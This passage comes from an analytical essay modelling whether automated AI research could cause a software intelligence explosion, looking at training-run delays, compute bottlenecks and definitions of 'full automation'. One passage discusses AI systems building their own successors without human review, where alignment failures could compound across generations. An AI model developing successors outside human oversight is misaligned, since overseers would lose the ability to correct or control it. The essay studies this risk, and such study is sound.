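so the gain is multiplied by at most the ratio in each cycle. With Burtsev's illustrative cycle of six months and a ratio of 1.39, a head start of one doubling in software becomes at most 1.9 doublings a year later, however many researchers the laboratory has. Going faster takes a shorter cycle or a higher ratio.

This limits how quickly gains compound but still allows very large gains within a cycle. In the strongest of Burtsev's scenarios, AI goes from a level chosen to represent general human competence to one chosen to represent superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than one cycle. The parameter values are invented, so the scenario is not a forecast, but it illustrates how progress could be fast even when the cycle is slow.

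### Which delays can shrink

Training a new model from scratch is probably the most important delay inside a laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that it can take three months or more. Using data on 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI finds that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. It expects the growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months.

The expected stop has an economic reason. A laboratory that trains for L years before a deadline must choose its algorithms and chips L years early. If these improve at a combined rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g, the rule in Epoch AI's earlier analysis. With software improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is 1.4 in logarithmic terms, and the best length is 8.6 months. If automated research made software progress ten times as fast,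 g would rise to about 11.3 and the best length would fall to 32 days. Faster progress therefore gives laboratories a reason to shorten training runs, and shorter runs reduce a delay that slows progress.

Better algorithms also let laboratories shorten training runs. In their essay for Forethought, Eth and Davidson suppose that training becomes 30 times as efficient. A laboratory could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days, and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it.

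Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. On its median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training time must also halve for the whole cycle to run twice as fast, and this uses up the efficiency gain from one more doubling. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most. If the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, for example, retraining raises that to two.

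The 20% figure is based on the assumption that laboratories have been shortening their training runs all along. If full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days and software is already doubling about once a month, the delay is much longer. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. With retraining that starts from a 30-day run, it takes 10 months.

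These simulations reach infinity only because they have no minimum training time. The laboratory retrains continuously, and each day of training is worth more as the algorithms improve. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if laboratories cannot split training across enough chips working in parallel. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. This suggests that some minimum training time exists, though nobody seems to have estimated it.

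A laboratory could also avoid retraining by improving the model it already has, through further fine-tuning, better tools or cheaper ways of running it. These improvements take effect almost at once, so a loop that includes them falls outside Li and colleagues' proof, which covers only loops in which all the feedback is subject to the delay. A single fast channel would produce an asymptote if it were strong enough to accelerate by itself.

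Ord doubts that the fastest channels can accelerate by themselves. An AI system could rewrite its scaffold, the program that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements unless the model also changed. Running models more efficiently is a better candidate, since the same compute could then run more AI researchers. But if Davidson and Houlden's corrections apply to running efficiency, r is too low for that channel to accelerate by itself.

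Long experiments also cause delay, but a laboratory has some choice over how long they take, because it can give each one more of its chips. Suppose an experiment needs 3% of the compute of a 100-day training run that uses the whole cluster. It takes 30 days on a tenth of the cluster and three days on all of it, provided the calculation can be divided that finely. Running ten such experiments one after another on the whole cluster takes the same 30 days as running them side by side, but each result arrives in time to shape the next experiment. More efficient algorithms could shorten the three days further, unless the experiment has to grow along with the models it is about.

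Construction is the slowest. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that now print the finest circuits takes decades, while improving pretraining takes months. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they design and work twice as fast after each doubling of computing speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But faster research doesn't shorten construction, so if building and equipping a plant takes 18 months of the first two years, better research can cut the cycle only to 18 months. Robots might shorten construction, at the steeply rising cost that GATE assigns to rapid expansion, but they are unlikely to eliminate it.

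### Elapsed time as an input

Elapsed time can be treated as an input to research, and by the criterion of accumulability it is fixed over every period. A year would still have twelve months if software were 10% better. Unlike other fixed inputs, the number of months in a year also cannot grow for outside reasons.

AI progress can still reduce the time research needs, just as it can reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. An AI researcher that thinks 30 times as fast can do a month of thinking in a day, and a better training algorithm can produce the same model in a shorter run. If every step could be shortened almost to zero, time would not be an essential input and the simple equations would be a fair guide. But even one necessary step with a minimum duration makes time a bottleneck and limits the number of generations per year.

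A minimum generation time prevents the growth curve from becoming vertical, but does not by itself keep progress at a manageable speed. If software doubles in each generation, a three-month minimum would still allow the software level to rise 16-fold a year, compared with about threefold now. A one-month minimum would allow a rise of about 4,000-fold. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

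## How the choice of boundary changes the forecast, and objections to the criterion

Changing the boundary can turn a forecast of AI progress from an explosion into a fizzle, even when every estimate of the returns to research stays the same. Suppose the returns to software research, r_S, are 1.2 and the returns to chip research, r_H, are 5. The first value is at the cautious end of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The second is the historical figure for calculations per dollar. The table applies both values to four boundaries, with λ at 0.6 in the last column.

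| What happens to compute | Quantity that must exceed one | Forecast | Each doubling of software takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs only cognitive labor | 1.2 | Explosion | 7% less time than the last |
| Compute is fixed, with a weight of two thirds | 0.4 | Fizzle | 23% more time |
| Chip research raises compute, and AI does a share f of it | 15f | Explosion if f is above about 7% | Less time, if f is above about 7% |
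| Compute is fixed and hard to replace | Falls toward zero | Fizzle below a ceiling | Eventually 41% more time |

If cognitive labor is the only input, the returns of 1.2 count in full. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on fixed compute, only a third of them count, which leaves 0.4. Any fixed input with more than a sixth of the weight would bring the returns below 1, which is enough to stop the explosion.

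Now let the chips improve. Companies spend the same amount on chips every year, so in the long run compute grows only as fast as chip quality, at a rate g_H. Better software and better chips both supply more AI labor, which grows at g_S + g_H. Software research gets a third of its effort from AI labor and two thirds from compute:

g_S = 1.2 × [(g_S + g_H)/3 + 2g_H/3] = 0.4g_S + 1.2g_H

0.6g_S = 1.2g_H

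AI does a share f of chip research, and a constant number of people do the rest:

g_H = 5f(g_S + g_H)

(1 − 5f)g_H = 5f·g_S

At the threshold for an explosion, growth in software and growth in chips just sustain each other, so both equations hold. Multiplying the chip equation by 0.6 and replacing 0.6g_S with 1.2g_H gives

0.6(1 − 5f) = 6f

so f is 0.6/9, or about 6.7%. Put another way, 1% better chips eventually bring 2% better software and therefore 3% more AI labor, and the extra labor improves chips by a further 15f%. With AI doing 5% of chip research, that is 0.75%, and each round is weaker than the one before. At 10% it is 1.5%, and each round is stronger.

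The 7% figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Halving r_H would raise it to 13%. The equations also leave out bottlenecks inside chip research and the time factories need to make better chips.

If compute is fixed and hard to replace, no value of r produces an explosion. Speed is capped, at about 30 times today's level in Forethought's example, where ρ is −0.2.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is also 1.2, but it is easy to put in the wrong row. It already includes a weight of one half on labor, so multiplying it by a third would count the shortage of chips twice. Without the weight, their returns would be 2.4, and a third of that is 0.8, which still changes their forecast from an explosion to a fizzle. Two people who both quote returns of 1.2 may therefore disagree by a factor of two about the same laboratory, if only one of them has included the weight.

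### The argument for the criterion

The case for drawing the boundary around accumulable inputs can be set out as follows.

People who claim that AI research is, or soon will be, fully automated usually mean to support a forecast that AI progress can sustain its pace without an increase in any outside input.

The second premise is that whether progress can sustain itself depends on how the supply of each essential input responds to AI progress, not on who supplies it.

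Premise 3: AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the supply of some essential input did not respond.

Preliminary conclusion: That AI does all the work of AI researchers is not enough to support the forecast.

Main conclusion: A boundary meant to support the forecast should contain the inputs whose supply AI progress can increase.

The argument seems valid, so any fault must lie in its premises. The first premise, about what people mean, is the easiest to dispute. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a future in which AI systems build their own successors. They conclude that the pace of progress would then depend on the supply of compute and on how fast the systems found more efficient algorithms. But they are at least as worried about control. They write that people would need much better ways to secure, monitor and shape such systems,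 and that rare failures of alignment (behavior that departs from what the developers intended) could compound from one generation to the next. For that worry, it matters a great deal who does the work. A laboratory with returns of 0.4 and no people in it would improve more and more slowly, but there would still be nobody reading its code. The first premise is true of claims about speed, but the criterion doesn't apply to other claims, such as those about control.

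Forecasts that AI will be able to build its own successor are easy to confuse with forecasts that effective compute will grow faster. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues list this alongside an August 2025 survey that asked how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) gave it 8%. Some of the gap comes from the nine months between the forecasts, and some perhaps from Clark's optimism. But all of the forecasts could be right, because an AI that can build its successor may still have to wait for chips.

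The second premise follows from the production function, in which it makes no difference whether people or machines supply an input. Still, who does the work is often good evidence of how supply will respond, since the number of people responds so little. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. To the extent that the automated reviewer can replace people, review is moving from the fixed inputs to the accumulable ones because AI has taken over some of the work. The premise is true, but being supplied by machines and being accumulable go together more often than one would expect from the premise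 alone.

The third premise, that some essential input would fail to respond, is empirical and could be false, for example if better software reduced the resources needed for every experiment in the same proportion.

Favaro and Clark, however, give the premise some support themselves. They define the goal as an AI system that can develop its successor "given enough compute", so they treat compute as something the system has to receive. In answer to the objection that AI lacks research judgment, they argue that great ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They think the speed of this process depends mainly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. If they are right, progress is limited less by AI's lack of judgment than it seems, and more by the compute available for experiments.

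### Does the criterion track automation at all?

One might object that whether research is fully automated is a different question from whether progress will explode. Progress in a laboratory staffed only by AI, with labor as its only input and returns of 0.7, slows down with every doubling. Progress can also explode under partial automation, as it does in the table once AI does 7% of chip research. Tadepalli derives conditions for an explosion in a model where people always keep some of the tasks. If the boundary is meant to predict whether progress will explode, the objector says, we should test for explosions directly, without asking whether research is automated.

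This is partly mistaken, because growth can fizzle when every input is accumulable and explode when some inputs are fixed. In the laboratory with returns of 0.7, every input responds to AI progress, but growth still fizzles. In the invented laboratory with an r of 1.6, human review was fixed with a weight of 0.2, but growth still exploded because 1.6 × 0.8 is 1.28, which is above 1. The criterion identifies which inputs respond, and this gives the accumulable share, s, but a forecast also requires r.

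The rest of the objection is right. Accumulability is not automation in the ordinary sense either, since a chip factory full of human workers can be inside the boundary. If "fully automated" was always a poor name for independence from outside supply, as a defender can say, it would be better to drop the name than to redefine it. "AI does all the research, and the supply of chips is fixed" is slightly longer than "AI research is fully automated" but much less open to dispute.

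Tadepalli's work suggests asking how fast AI is taking over research instead of when research becomes fully automated, because he argues that the speed is much easier to measure. This would make the boundary around tasks unnecessary, but it still requires a boundary around inputs, because Tadepalli has to decide what to hold constant. He holds constant both the number of researchers and the stock of chips. He keeps the chips fixed because compute is unlikely to respond on the short timescales that concern people worried about an explosion, so he is applying the criterion of accumulability over a short period.

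### Fixed inputs that hardly matter

A list of fixed inputs can also mislead because some of them make almost no difference. Human programmers, for example, stop mattering once AI writes code as well as they do. The inputs that do matter vary greatly in their effect. Two rows of the table place compute outside the boundary, one with a weight of two thirds and the other as something hard to replace, and the criterion alone does not distinguish them. With the weight of two thirds, a million times as much AI labor would raise research effort a hundredfold, and more labor would raise it further. If compute is hard to replace, with ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, no amount of labor could raise research effort more than 32-fold.

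Defenders can answer that the boundary was always meant to cover only inputs that research can't do without. This helps with the programmers but not with the chips. When inputs multiply together, research stops if any one of them is missing, so each is essential, but a fixed supply of one doesn't put a ceiling on output. Defenders still have to say how much weight a fixed input has and how easily other inputs can replace it.

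A better reply is that those questions arise only for fixed inputs. When every input keeps pace with the software level, neither the weights nor the elasticity of substitution affects the condition for an explosion. It therefore makes sense to ask first whether AI progress increases an input's supply, because the answer may make the harder measurements unnecessary. If the answer is no, those measurements are still needed.

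### Uncertain elasticities and uncertain periods

Those harder measurements are uncertain. When r is 1.2, one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ implies an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and the other implies a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. The choice of period adds further doubt. A fair objection is that the criterion replaces a dispute over definitions with one over quantities that nobody has measured reliably.

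But the forecast depends on the numbers whichever definition is used, and a definition that doesn't mention compute only makes this harder to see. People who disagree about the numbers can at least make progress by collecting data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or, more cheaply, run the same experiment with AI labor in place of human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

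The survey would rely on a property of the production function. If the inputs multiply together, the speedup from doubling both equals the product of the speedups from doubling each alone. If the inputs are hard to substitute for each other, it is larger than that product. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the inputs have equal weights, so that doubling both makes progress 1.52 times as fast. The product of the separate speedups is then also 1.52 if σ is one. It is 1.49 if ρ is −0.2, where unlimited labor could multiply research effort by at most 32, and 1.41 if ρ is −1, where it could only double research effort. A manager might notice the difference between 1.41 and 1.52, but nobody can guess accurately enough to tell 1.49 from 1.52. A survey could therefore perhaps detect a very low ceiling but would be useless for a high one. Detecting a high ceiling would require the experiments, which are expensive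 because they have to push labor far beyond its usual ratio to compute before the results differ from those with no ceiling.

The criterion's dependence on a period seems less damaging. Chips can be fixed over six months and accumulable over ten years without contradiction, just as rent is a fixed cost until the lease ends. But anyone using the criterion must name the period, and most claims about full automation do not name one.

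### Rival definitions

Davidson and Houlden observe that "full automation" is vague, because a company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones, and the consequences would be very different. They therefore stipulate 30 AI systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much cognitive labor. Even with this definition, five AI researchers' estimates of the speedup in AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the separate sources of the speedup, the mean rose to 14.

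Cunningham and colleagues' test is whether AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. They treat whether progress sustains itself as a separate question. Favaro and Clark's threshold is an AI system that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself. Clark, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), adds that each version of Claude could then come from the previous one "without human involvement".

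The table applies these definitions to five cases. The last column lists the essential inputs that remain fixed. In every case except the last, the number of chips is constant, and reducing the compute each experiment needs does not make up for it.

| Case | Davidson and Houlden | Cunningham and colleagues | Favaro and Clark | Essential inputs still fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all research, at 900 times the old labor | Automated | Automatable | Met | Experiment compute |
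| AI matches researchers at ten times their cost | Not automated | Not automatable | Met | Experiment compute |
| AI could do everything, but a person must approve each training run | Automated, but outside their scenario | Automatable | Not met | Experiment compute, approvals |
| People do the last 1% of tasks, and their share keeps shrinking | Not automated | Not automatable | Not met | Experiment compute, human labor |
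| AI does all research, and its revenue buys ever more chips | Automated, but outside their scenario | Automatable | Met | None, over several years |

The definitions differ most clearly when an AI can do the research but costs ten times as much as human researchers. Favaro and Clark's threshold concerns what a system can do if it has the compute, so cost doesn't matter. Under the equal-cost definition, a laboratory with this AI has not reached automatability. This definition describes the present better, since a company would have little reason to use the more expensive researchers. But AI labor is still accumulable. If the efficiency of running models doubles every nine months, as in Tadepalli's calibration, the cost gap closes in about two and a half years on the same chips. The equal-cost definition dates automation to when the gap closes, and an observer who watched only for that date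 would miss how predictable it was.

Davidson and Houlden's definition may still apply when an approval is compulsory, because the person who signs need not be a researcher. They avoid this problem by assuming that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Favaro and Clark's threshold has the opposite weakness. It counts both a single signature each year and a review that holds up every change as human involvement, although only the review slows research. How much approvals slow research depends on how many it needs and how many approvals people can give.

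All three definitions give the same answer in the last case as in the first, because buying chips doesn't change who does the research. But the forecasts may be opposite. If Ho and Whitfill's weights are right and the company's supply of chips keeps up with its software, buying chips raises the accumulable share from about a third to one. At returns of 1.2, progress would fizzle at the lower share and explode at the higher one.

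"None" in that row also overlooks elapsed time, which is an essential fixed input if any step of research has a minimum length. Every possible laboratory would then fail the criterion if it were used as a pass-or-fail test. The criterion is more useful for drawing up the list in the last column, with a period and a rough weight for each entry.

The laboratory where people still do a shrinking share of the work is a problem for all three definitions and for the criterion. The definitions count its research as not yet automated, and the criterion counts human labor as a fixed input, yet Tadepalli's model allows an explosion there. The case is plausible, since Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from newer AI systems are likely approaching the level an explosion needs while people still choose the research directions. If they are right, progress could begin to sustain itself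 before research is fully automated by anyone's definition.
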